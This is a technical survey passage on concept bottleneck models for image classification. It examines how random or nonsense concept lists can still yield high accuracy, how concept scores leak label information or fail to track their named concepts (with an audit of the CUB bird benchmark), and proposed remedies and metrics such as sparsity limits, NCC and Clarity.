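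The toy output has w = (1, 3), with squared length 10. If the two features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the theorem gives an average error of at most 10 × (1 - 1/2) = 5 for a single random unit. Used alone, the unit z1 + z2 leaves an error of 2, and the perpendicular unit z1 - z2 leaves 8. The errors of every perpendicular pair add up to 10, so the average over all directions is exactly 5.

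The bound is exact when the features vary equally in all directions, as they do here. Real features usually vary much more along some directions than others, so far fewer random units may be enough. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the point to features near a low-dimensional curved surface. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between points on such a surface, so a sufficiently flexible head could still recover the features. Accuracy can also level off well before the error reaches zero, because a prediction changes only when a different logit becomes the largest.

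### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli and colleagues tested the argument with deliberately useless concepts, as part of a framework they call CBM-Suite. They used a ResNet-50 backbone to classify photographs from the hundred classes of ImageNet100. One concept list came from GPT-3. Another consisted of 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan". A third contained nouns, adjectives and verbs from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, including "mancipatio" and "magistrate".

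The target scores came from SAIL, an image-text model that, like CLIP, can compare any string with an image. Even "hboxpfschan" therefore has a measurable similarity to every photograph, and each string is in effect an arbitrary direction in the model's embedding space.

With a linear encoder, the random strings and the Roman-law terms each gave over 85 per cent accuracy. The linear network in the paper's ablation, which used relevant concepts, reached 87.96 per cent, and a linear probe reached 91.30 per cent.

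The researchers then switched to their encoder with a ReLU. (The paper's abstract places the non-linearity between the scores and the classifier, but the method section puts it inside the encoder and keeps the classifier linear.) Accuracy now depended on the concept list. It was roughly 25 points lower with random strings than with the GPT-3 concepts, and varied much more over the ten training runs.

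The ReLU also reduced accuracy when the concepts were relevant. To recover some of that accuracy, Tapli and colleagues used distillation, which trains the head to match the linear probe's logits as well as predict the true labels.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet100 (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30 |
| Linear encoder | 87.96 |
| Linear encoder with distillation | 90.37 |
| Non-linear encoder | 82.27 |
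| Non-linear encoder with distillation | 85.56 |

The ReLU lowers the score by 5.7 points without distillation and 4.8 with it. A stronger backbone nearly closes the gap to the probe. With the image model Perception Encoder as the backbone and SigLIP instead of SAIL for the targets, the distilled non-linear network scored 96.14 per cent and the probe 96.56.

### Comparing a concept list with a random one

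How well meaningless concepts perform depends on the task and the number of units. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, compared real concepts with phrases from an English dictionary. They used a version of CLIP with 512 features as the backbone and a head with no sparsity penalty. LaBo uses concepts that a language model wrote for the task. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Concepts | Dictionary phrases | LaBo | Linear probe |
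|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |

The real concepts add between 1 and 2.5 points on the three collections of everyday objects and almost 13 on the birds. Random phrases do worse on the birds than the theorem might suggest for 400 units and 512 features. CLIP encodes many phrases similarly, so 400 dictionary phrases probably cover fewer usable directions than 400 rows of random numbers. The theorem's full-rank assumption then fails, and the choice of concepts starts to affect accuracy.

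Wang and Paschke measure the relative gain in accuracy over random concepts. For LaBo, the gain is 1.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 24.7 per cent on the bird dataset. A large gain is evidence that the concept list as a whole supplies useful directions, but not that the unit named "black wing" responds to black wings, since a unit can supply a useful direction even if its name is wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls of this kind for interpretability research in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which linear probes and sparse autoencoders give plausible results on networks with random weights. It proposes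 also running every analysis on a randomised network, as a minimum check. One error it lists is claiming that a network computes a concept because the concept can be decoded from it.

Tapli and colleagues propose a check that needs no training. It takes an image's hundred highest concept scores, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and calculates their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all hundred score the same. On ImageNet100, with SAIL, the average entropy was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

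The check works much less well with CLIP. On ImageNet100, the GPT-3 concepts and the Roman-law terms are nearly tied, at 4.479 and 4.480. On the bird photographs, the Roman-law terms score better than the human-chosen bird attributes, at 4.42 against 4.46.

### Does the network bypass its concepts?

Tapli and colleagues conclude from their results that a linear network bypasses its concept layer and "ignores the concept layer entirely". The algebra does not support so strong a claim. If the network ignored its concept scores, changing one would not change the output, but in the toy network, changing c2 from 2 to 0 raises the output from 6 to 8. The two matrices can be merged mathematically, but the network in use computes the scores and then the logits from them.

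Merging is possible even when the concepts are good. Suppose radiologists confirmed that every concept score in a linear x-ray network was correct. Its two matrices would still multiply into one, and a nonsense layer of the same rank could still replace its concept layer. Similarly, a sailor can record a ship's position as distances north and east, or as distances along two arbitrary slanted lines, and work out the same course from either. The slanted lines don't make the northward distance wrong, but getting the course right doesn't show that the distance labeled "north" was measured northward.

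Schmalwasser and colleagues tested separately whether a network classifies accurately and whether its concept scores are correct. They used computer-drawn images of single objects, in 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture, so the true concepts were known exactly. They trained linear concept layers with labels from different sources and fitted a head to each. They then replaced each head with a fixed rule that always gives the right class when the concept scores are right.

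| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy, trained head (%) | Task accuracy, fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, but on abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 (an image model) | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO (an object detector) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

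When the linear network is trained with true labels from the same kind of image, its concept scores are correct, and a fixed rule that relies on their meaning classifies every image correctly, so linearity doesn't prevent a network from learning its concepts. With labels from Grounding DINO, the trained head is just as accurate, but the fixed rule is barely better than guessing, which would be right 2.8 per cent of the time. The detector rarely recognised the drawn shapes. Concept accuracy is still 85 per cent, probably because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" is usually right.

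A trained head scored 99 or 100 per cent in every case, so its accuracy did not show whether the concepts were good or bad. Tapli and colleagues are right about the weaker claim that a bottleneck with a full-rank concept layer and a dense head does not force predictions to rest on the named concepts. This still matters to anyone who buys or builds such a network, because people often present the bottleneck as a constraint that does.

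### Would a non-linear encoder secure the meaning?

Nonsense concepts work because their scores carry enough information for the head to make its predictions. According to Tapli and colleagues, the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. It does stop the two matrices from merging, but the scores of a non-linear encoder can carry just as much information, so nonsense concepts can still work.

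For any number x, ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) = x. An encoder with two hidden units per feature can use this to reproduce any linear encoder exactly, including the nonsense units of the toy network:

"Tuesday" = ReLU(z1) - ReLU(-z1) + ReLU(z2) - ReLU(-z2)

If the hidden layer is wide enough, a lack of capacity can't explain why random strings did so much worse with the ReLU, so the cause must lie in the solution that training found. Tapli and colleagues don't isolate the cause, though the large differences between runs suggest that optimisation plays a part. The same reasoning applies to the 5.7-point drop with relevant concepts when the ReLU was used.

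In another example, Schmalwasser and colleagues pass random scores through tanh, a reversible function that squashes every number into the range from -1 to 1. If there are enough units and the features lie in a linear subspace, a head that reverses the tanh and then undoes the random matrix reproduces the original predictions exactly. This head is no longer linear, but the example shows that a non-linear step after the random layer need not remove any information. A more flexible head only makes the information easier to exploit.

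The ReLU network's results support the same conclusion. The distilled network in the comparison reached about 85 per cent with relevant concepts, so a fall of 25 points leaves about 60 per cent with random strings, compared with 1 per cent for guessing among a hundred classes. Since the strings mean nothing, all of the remaining accuracy comes from information that the names don't describe. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled networks need further tests for leakage. Distillation is a particular reason to run them, because it trains the head to imitate the outputs of a probe that never used any concepts.

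With the ReLU, the network's accuracy depends on the concept list but is about five points lower. Accuracy is therefore a better test of the list than it is in a linear network, though it is still weak evidence about any single unit.

### Allowing only a few concepts per class

Another remedy keeps both layers linear and limits how many concepts the head can use. To undo a random layer, the head must combine many random rows for every class. With a thousand features and five random units, the theorem's bound is only half a per cent lower than with no units. By contrast, a few well-chosen concepts can provide much of the information needed to identify a class.

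*VLG-CBM* measures this with the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero entries in W_F) / (number of classes)

The paper recommends comparing networks at the same NEC and uses five, which a person can easily inspect. To reach an NEC of five, the researchers weaken the sparsity penalty step by step until the head has about the right number of weights, then delete the smallest weights.

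Their own network gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector. A language model lists visual features for each class, and the detector looks for these features in the images of that class and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence is above 0.15, and the concept layer learns to predict these labels. Judged against human labels for the bird photographs, the detector found 97 per cent of the attributes present, and 72 per cent of its detections were correct.

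The next table gives accuracies in per cent at an NEC of five. The last column uses a ResNet-18 that was already trained to classify the birds, and the others use CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55 | 29.52 | 18.04 | 25.37 | 68.91 |
| LM4CV | 53.72 | 14.64 | 3.77 | 3.63 | – |
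| LaBo | 78.69 | 44.82 | 24.27 | 41.97 | – |
| Label-free (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 84.05 | 56.52 | 52.88 | 31.35 | 53.51 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55 | 65.73 | 59.74 | 60.38 | 75.79 |

LM4CV does worse than a random layer because its dense head can meet the five-concept limit only by using the same five concepts for all classes. In the CLIP columns, random units score clearly below most trained ones under this limit. Without it, a random layer came close to the best accuracy on CIFAR-10.

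The limit's effect on random units depends on the backbone, and is much weaker with the ResNet-18. Five random units per species gave 68.91 per cent accuracy on 200 species, 15 points more than the label-free concepts and within eight points of the unrestricted network's 76.70 per cent. A backbone trained on the birds probably groups the photographs of each species so tightly that almost any few directions can tell the species apart. The head can also pick the five most useful of 512 random units for each species, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

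A sparse head also has the advantage that a short list of concepts can account for its decisions. Many explanations list only the five concepts with the largest effect. *VLG-CBM* tests whether such a list is enough by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class on the bird dataset. This changed 49 per cent of the label-free network's predictions, 81 per cent of LaBo's and 98 per cent of LM4CV's. It changed only 0.12 per cent of VLG-CBM's, but that head had about five weights per class to begin with, so a small change was almost guaranteed. The other figures show that when a head has many weights, a short list can leave out concepts that affect the prediction.

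Wang and Paschke limit the concepts differently. They arrange the classes in a decision tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts. A prediction depends mainly on the concepts along its path. On CIFAR-10 this tree uses about seven concepts per class instead of 57, and reaches 91.59 per cent accuracy with real concepts and 76.46 per cent with dictionary phrases. But random phrases can still score well if the tree has enough of them. When every branching point received as many random phrases as the whole flat network, the tree's accuracy closely followed that of the flat network.

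### When a concept is the class under another name

Limiting the number of concepts can't make them meaningful if training turns the units into class detectors. In the toy network, a single unit that computes z1 + 3 z2, with weight 1, gives the right output. A network with only this unit would be the sparsest possible but also the least informative, and the unit could be named "striped".

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in VLG-CBM. (This is a different team from the one that developed LICEM.) The detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes that the concept was written for. A concept written for one species therefore gets positive labels only on photographs of that species, and a unit that learns those labels has nearly learned to recognize the species.

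One test ran the original procedure on the bird photographs with every concept replaced by a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The word "bird" was included to make the detector more likely to find something. With these phrases, the network was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per prediction, and real concepts did no better. When the detector instead checked every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and the real ones did slightly better when the network used few concepts.

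This weakens the case for VLG-CBM's results at five concepts, because much of its lead on the bird dataset may come from class information in the labels rather than from better grounding. The test covered only that dataset, but the labelling procedure is the same for the others.

De Santis and colleagues also object to NEC itself. With three classes and an NEC of five, the whole network can use at most 15 concepts, even if one class includes very different kinds of image, such as ImageNet's peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. For each image and class, they rank the concepts by the absolute size of their contributions and count how many are needed to reach 95 per cent of the total. The NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes. A class can therefore have many non-zero weights and still have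 a low NCC, as long as a few concepts dominate for each image.

For the input z1 = 3 and z2 = 1, the toy network's contributions are 8 and -2. Their absolute values add to 10, and the larger is only 80 per cent of that, so the NCC is two. Like the contributions, the NCC depends on where zero is set on the concept scores. De Santis and colleagues standardise the scores, so a concept at its average level counts as contributing nothing.

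Their own network, Mechanistic CBM, takes its concepts from the backbone. A sparse autoencoder splits the backbone's features into units, and GPT-4.1 names each unit after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. De Santis and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis and have GPT-4.1 label about a thousand images for each concept. They then train a new linear concept layer on those labels and a sparse linear head on top. The table gives percentage accuracies at an NCC of five.

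| Network | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| Label-free | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-name, larger CLIP model | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| VLG-CBM, every image checked | 69.12 | 64.55 | not run |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

Mechanistic CBM stays within three to seven points of the unrestricted network. Its units also predict their own labels better. On the birds, they rank an image with the concept above one without it about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for VLG-CBM with every image checked. De Santis and colleagues treat this only as a sign of consistency, because the test labels come from the same automatic annotator as the training labels. They found that GPT-4.1's labels for the birds matched human labels in 69 per cent of cases, although the human labels are themselves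 unreliable.

This network can also score well with random phrases as its concepts. With three to five contributing concepts, it is clearly more accurate when the concepts are real. From about ten upwards, it is about as accurate with random phrases. De Santis and colleagues conclude that a low number of contributing concepts (NCC) reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, because networks with random phrases still score far above chance.

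### Equally accurate networks with different reasons

Even when every concept score is right, accuracy leaves open which concepts the head relies on. Give the toy network a third unit, c2' = z1 + 2 z2, alongside c1 and c2. All of the following heads then compute z1 + 3 z2:

| Weight of c1 | Weight of c2 | Weight of c2' |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | -1 | 0 |
| -1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |

The three networks have identical scores, but c1 raises the output in two of them and lowers it in the third. Whenever a concept layer has more units than the features have directions, infinitely many heads give the same predictions.

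Statisticians call the collection of models that perform almost equally well a Rashomon set. Feng and colleagues define it for concept bottlenecks as all networks whose combined task and concept error is at most ε above that of a reference network. They set ε at 0.03, which allows a loss of roughly 1.5 percentage points each in task and concept accuracy. They trained ten networks at once on each of five datasets. The networks shared a frozen backbone, but each had its own small trainable adjustments, and training penalized similar concept scores across networks. Both the concept layer and the head were linear.

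The networks relied on very different concepts to recognise beavers. One relied largely on the absence of concepts, including "stripes", "desert" and the ability to fly. Another used "chewteeth" and "small" as positive evidence. For a third, the absence of "hands" mattered most. In every example the paper shows, the concept predictions matched the true labels for the animal, so none of these explanations contains a false statement about beavers.

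Feng and colleagues also counted the different concepts that ranked among the ten most important in at least one network in the set. They found 59 for the animal photographs and 63 for the birds. Part of this variety comes from the penalty, which rewards it, but networks trained without it that differed only in their random starting values still produced counts of 43 and 51. Someone who trains one network in the usual way and reads its explanation is therefore seeing one of many explanations that the data would support equally well.

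The choice between such networks can have practical consequences. Ten networks predicted wavy hair in photographs of celebrities about equally well, but the gap between younger and older people in the share of wavy hair correctly recognised ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A developer could pick the fairest network without losing accuracy, or one that gives little weight to a doubtful concept such as "jungle" for deer. Feng and colleagues warn that the same freedom lets people pick whichever network has the most flattering explanation. They suggest fixing the selection criteria in advance and reporting the whole set of networks alongside the chosen one.

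*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". Its remedy is to fix both the list of concepts and what it means for a concept to be absent before training, so that explanations from different training runs at least use the same terms. This removes some of the freedom, but the three heads above also share a fixed list of concepts and still differ in the sign of c1.

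## Whether a unit tracks the concept it is named after

A user who sees that the unit "black wing" has a weight of +2 for the class "crow" will usually conclude that black wings are evidence for crows. That conclusion is sound only if the unit's score measures black wings and nothing else. The score can fail to meet this condition in two ways.

### Leakage and grounding

Take a collection of photographs with four equally common species. Crows and grackles have black wings, and the other two species don't.

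In one network, the score for "black wing" depends only on the wing but rises with the wing's gloss. Grackles have glossier wings than crows, so they score 0.9 and crows score 0.7, while other birds score 0.1. The score separates grackles from crows even though both have black wings. This is leakage, meaning the score carries information about the label beyond what the named concept expresses. A head that uses this information gives "black wing" a larger weight for "grackle" than for "crow". A user will take this to mean that black wings favour grackles over crows, but the head is using gloss, which isn't on the concept list.

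In a second network, the score is 1 if the photograph shows a heavy bill and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the two black-winged species are the only ones in this collection with heavy bills. The score then matches the concept label on every photograph and gives no more information about the species than the true concept does, so nothing leaks. But the score is not grounded, because people would not accept a heavy bill as evidence of black wings. A crow with white wings would still score 1. The weight of +2 is arithmetically correct, but it describes how the head responds to bills rather than wings.

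Schmalwasser and colleagues draw a similar line. They note that unfaithful concept scores can occur without leakage, and leakage without unfaithful scores.

### How leakage came to light

In early 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined bottlenecks with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an output. For concepts such as wing pattern and leg colour, some maps covered the whole bird. They also found that concept scores trained jointly with the task held more information about the label than the concepts themselves did, and suggested training the concept layer without the task.

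Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this remedy is not enough. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of images of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were both false for every remaining image. A second network predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. With the true concept values, it could only have guessed and been right 50 per cent of the time, but with the scores it was right 69 per cent of the time.

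Their explanation is that a score between 0 and 1 reflects the image's distance from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", which differs from digit to digit. The scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of -0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. In a linear concept layer, the score is this distance, up to scale. Training the concepts first, as many linear designs do, therefore keeps the final task from pushing extra information into the scores, but the scores can still leak it.

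The problem is worse when the bottleneck omits a relevant concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive when at least two of them were true. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only two of the concepts ranked a positive example above a negative one 99.9 per cent of the time. A network given the true values of those two concepts did so 87.5 per cent of the time. The two units' scores also encoded information about the third concept, and either score alone could predict it at about 75 per cent on the same ranking measure, where chance is 50.

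Adding an unnamed unit for the missing concept didn't remove information about other concepts from the named units. The extra unit matched the missing concept in only some training runs, and sometimes it also held information about the named concepts. Forcing the units to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated units can still depend on each other.

In 2022 Havasi and colleagues confirmed that continuous scores can encode task information that yes-or-no scores cannot. They proposed rounding the scores and passing the remaining information through a side channel. Rounding reduces leakage but does not rule it out, since Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captures more about the digits than one might expect.

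### Putting a number on leakage

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With four equally common species, the label has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing whether the wings are black removes 1 bit. The gloss-sensitive score also separates crows from grackles, so it removes 1.5 bits and leaks half a bit. The score based on bills removes 1 bit and leaks nothing.

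Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the two recognised forms of leakage as inequalities. Let C_i be the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i the network's score for it, and Y the label. Then

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) (task leakage)
I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) (leakage between concepts)

The first condition holds when the score contains more information about the label than the true concept does, and the second holds when the score contains more information about some other concept j than the true concept does.

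*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines a score for each kind of excess: concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage. The paper reports that both scores strongly predict how a network behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and that they are more robust than earlier measures. They are therefore useful for comparing networks before anyone corrects their concepts.

These leakage scores compare only the amount of information, not its content. Suppose a unit called "black wing" responded to crows and to one species with pale wings. It would supply 1 bit about the species, as much as the true concept, so the excess would be zero. Concept accuracy would detect the problem, since the unit would be wrong half the time. Neither measure would detect the unit that responds to bills. Leakage scores are also estimates, because a finite set of images isn't enough to compute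 the mutual information of a continuous score exactly.

### An audit of the bird benchmark

The most thorough test of both problems uses the bird photographs on which most of the field reports results. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) asked how bottlenecks reach species accuracies above 70 per cent and whether the 112 attributes can explain them.

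Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels. The audit first compares these with the original labels, for which one crowdworker judged each photograph. The two agree on about 82 per cent of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the judgements that the crowdworkers were sure of raises this to just 84 per cent, so carelessness doesn't explain much of the gap. The bird's pose hides some attributes, and others differ between males and females of a species. In about two thirds of the conflicts, the crowdworker saw an attribute that the species label marks as absent.

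A network that matched the crowdworkers' judgement of every photograph would have a concept accuracy of only about 82 per cent against the species labels. Standard bottlenecks score about 95 per cent, which they can do only by inferring attributes from the species. They score 81 per cent when the audit checks them against the labels for individual photographs.

Next, the researchers trained classifiers to name the species from the crowdworkers' labels alone. The best, a small non-linear network, was right 37.5 per cent of the time. An image network could legitimately exceed this figure, because the labels contain mistakes and a yes-or-no label discards differences of degree that the network may detect. But published bottlenecks are about twice as accurate, and the researchers spent the rest of the audit looking for the source of the difference.

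#### Information that bypasses the scores

One possible source is a path around the concept scores. The audit tests for this by fitting a linear probe to predict the species from a trained network's concept scores, then comparing the probe's predictions with the network's own. The audit covers a joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, whose head takes an embedding of 16 numbers for each concept. Like LICEM's embeddings, these can carry information that bypasses the concept scores. All figures are percentages of species identified correctly.

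| Concept labels | Network | Network's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By species | Joint bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| By species | Concept embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| By photograph | Joint bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| By photograph | Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The embedding model clearly uses information that is missing from its scores and accounts for up to 15 points. A probe on the embeddings recovers nearly all of it. The joint bottleneck has little or no bypass, so the information behind its extra accuracy must already be in its scores.

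Rounding the concept scores to yes or no hardly matters when every image of a species has the same concept labels. Each species then has its own pattern of 112 yes-or-no values, and a network that recognises the species can reproduce that pattern, so the rounded scores can still identify the species.

#### Information inside the scores

Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each concept score can depend on, to find out how species information gets into the scores. With a ResNet-50 backbone, every score can use the whole photograph. BagNet backbones compute each feature from one small square patch, and the concept score is the best match over all patches. The researchers trained only on concept labels and then fitted a linear probe to the frozen scores.

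| What one score can depend on | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With the 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy drops by about five points and species accuracy by 29. Most of the species information in the ordinary scores therefore seems to come from outside any small patch. A BagNet may also be a weaker network in other ways, and the researchers do not treat the difference as an exact measure of how much the information outside the patch contributes. They also point out that the patch network's 43 per cent is close to the 37.5 per cent reference, but the network was trained on species labels, while the reference uses labels for individual photographs. When trained on labels for individual photographs,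 the patch network reaches 25 per cent, well below the reference.

Letting the species task influence the concept scores raised the patch network's species accuracy from 43 to 55 per cent but lowered its concept accuracy from 90 to 71 per cent, as critics of joint training would predict.

The audit also points to a route that is specific to linear concept layers. A linear score is a dot product, which one can write as

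c_j = ‖w_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j

where w_j is the concept's row in W_c and θ_j is the angle between that row and the features z. The angle shows how well the image matches the concept. But the score also grows with the length of the features, which is the same for all concepts, so a photograph with long features can raise many scores at once. In one standard bottleneck, the two lengths explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the scores and the angle 0.3 per cent. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut species accuracy from 40 to 3 per cent and left concept accuracy almost unchanged. That bottleneck was far less accurate than most to begin with, so the exact shares may not carry over to better ones.

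#### Where the scores look

A score computed from a patch has a known location, so its grounding can be checked directly. For each concept that the patch network correctly detected, the researchers compared the location of the best-matching patch with the marked position of the relevant body part. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the two were within about 34 pixels of each other on an image 224 pixels wide.

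| Body part in the concept's name | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels by photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

When concept labels were assigned by species, the network relied mostly on the head, whatever the concept. The head identifies the species well, so it also predicts labels for other parts of the bird, such as wing colour. This is a real example of the problem illustrated by the imaginary unit that responds to bills. Labelling photographs individually reduced this reliance considerably, though the scores for tails and legs were still poorly localised.

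A second check, which also works for networks without patches, is to blur parts of the image. In the patch network, blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by 0.44 on a scale from -1 to 1, much more than blurring a random area did. But the drop was 0.76 for head concepts and only 0.14 for concepts about other parts. In the concept embedding model, blurring the named part lowered the score by just 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.02 more than a random blur. Yet the same blur changed the model's predicted species in 19 per cent of cases, even though the concept scores barely changed.

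Other groups have found the same insensitivity. Saralajew and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which most concepts of standard bottlenecks failed a similar location test with eight different backbones. Jeon and colleagues found that the scores of label-free networks kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after they deleted the relevant region.

The audit covers one dataset and doesn't test the effect of correcting a concept. It tests a precondition for useful corrections, which is that a unit tracks the concept it is named after. If the head has learned to treat the "curved beak" score as a sign of the species, a person who changes the score to match the beak gives it a different meaning from the one the head learned.

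### Which labelling mistakes matter

The bird labels taught the patch network to look at heads, but wrong labels don't always do such damage. Schmalwasser and colleagues work out when they do. They call a concept layer faithful if its parameters minimise the expected concept error on images of the actual task, measured against the true concepts. Suppose training uses substitute labels, for example from CLIP, and let δ be the substitute label minus the true one. For the usual kinds of linear concept layer, the result is still faithful if

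E[δ z] = 0

for every concept, where E is the average over images and z the features. The condition holds if the labels are right. It also holds if the mistakes have an average of zero and no correlation with any feature, because they then cancel out during training.

Random labelling errors tend to cancel out during training, which explains why a layer in the experiment with drawn shapes got 98 per cent of the concepts right even though 25 per cent of its training labels were randomly wrong. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if a labeller reports a boat in every image that contains water, the unit named "boat" learns to detect water. The errors in the species labels for birds are plausibly systematic, since they depend on the species and the pose, and both affect the features.

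Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using the average correlation between labelling mistakes and features as a warning sign. It was far higher for automatic labels than for random errors, as the theory predicts, but it is less useful for choosing between labellers. By this measure, Grounding DINO was the best of the three they tested, with an average correlation of 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the layer trained on its labels did worst in the earlier test with a fixed rule.

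Even when every label is right, concept examples from a different dataset can be a problem, because a direction that separates striped from plain fabrics may not separate striped from plain animals. The suggested check is to train a classifier on the images' features to tell the two datasets apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the datasets is 2(1 - 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. Across four sets of drawn images, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the concept error from training on one set and testing on another. Unlike the first check, this one needs no concept labels for the task, so anyone who builds a network from borrowed examples can run it.

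### Counting the right concepts

Overall concept accuracy also rewards units that nearly always output "absent". Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore look only at the concepts that a network reports as present. Precision is the share of these that human annotators also marked as present in that image. Their measure, Clarity, combines precision P with sparsity S, the share of concepts that are inactive for an image, and task accuracy A:

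Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

This is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low, so an accurate network with wrong concepts still scores low.

Panousis and Marcos used the 312 original bird attributes as the concept list for several designs. For each design, they chose the activity threshold that gave the highest Clarity.

| Network | Species accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
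|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 61.7 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Post-hoc (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | 55.5 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Label-free (Oikarinen and colleagues) | 70.1 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Their own, scores from CLIP | 76.4 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Their own, scores learned from human labels | 77.5 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The last two networks are almost equally accurate and equally sparse, but one has three times the other's precision on concepts. Annotators marked 28 of the 312 attributes in one of the two photographs the paper shows and 30 in the other, so choosing attributes at random would give a precision of roughly 0.1, and the post-hoc network's precision is barely higher.

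The comparison somewhat disadvantages the post-hoc and label-free designs, which their developers intended for much longer concept lists. CLIP also detects these attributes poorly, ranking images with an attribute above images without it only 54 to 57 per cent of the time. The label-free network still identified 70 per cent of the birds, so its head must have used scores that are only weakly related to the attributes they are named after.

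In a survey, fifty people saw only the active concepts and their contributions for 30 images and judged whether the network had classified each image correctly. Their average confidence in a network had a correlation of 0.97 with its Clarity, compared with 0.94 for precision alone. The reported significance levels imply that the correlation with Clarity is based on only eight networks. The survey measured how much people trusted a network, which is different from whether they could tell its correct classifications from its incorrect ones.

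Precision is more informative than Clarity as a whole for interpreting weights. The standard bottleneck has the highest precision in the table, but its Clarity is lower than the best network's because it recognises fewer species. But precision measures only whether the concept is present in the image. A unit that predicts a black wing from the head can have excellent precision, so this kind of test complements the blurring and location tests but can't replace them.

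### When a concept is missing

Even perfectly grounded scores without leakage can have misleading weights if the list omits a concept that matters. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, analyse this for networks with a linear concept layer and a linear head. Suppose the answer depends on a known concept c and a missing concept u through

t = a c + b u + noise

and is "yes" when t is positive. Let c and u both have variance 1 and a correlation of r. In this simple case, their theorem gives the best weight for c, in a classifier that sees only c, as a + r b.

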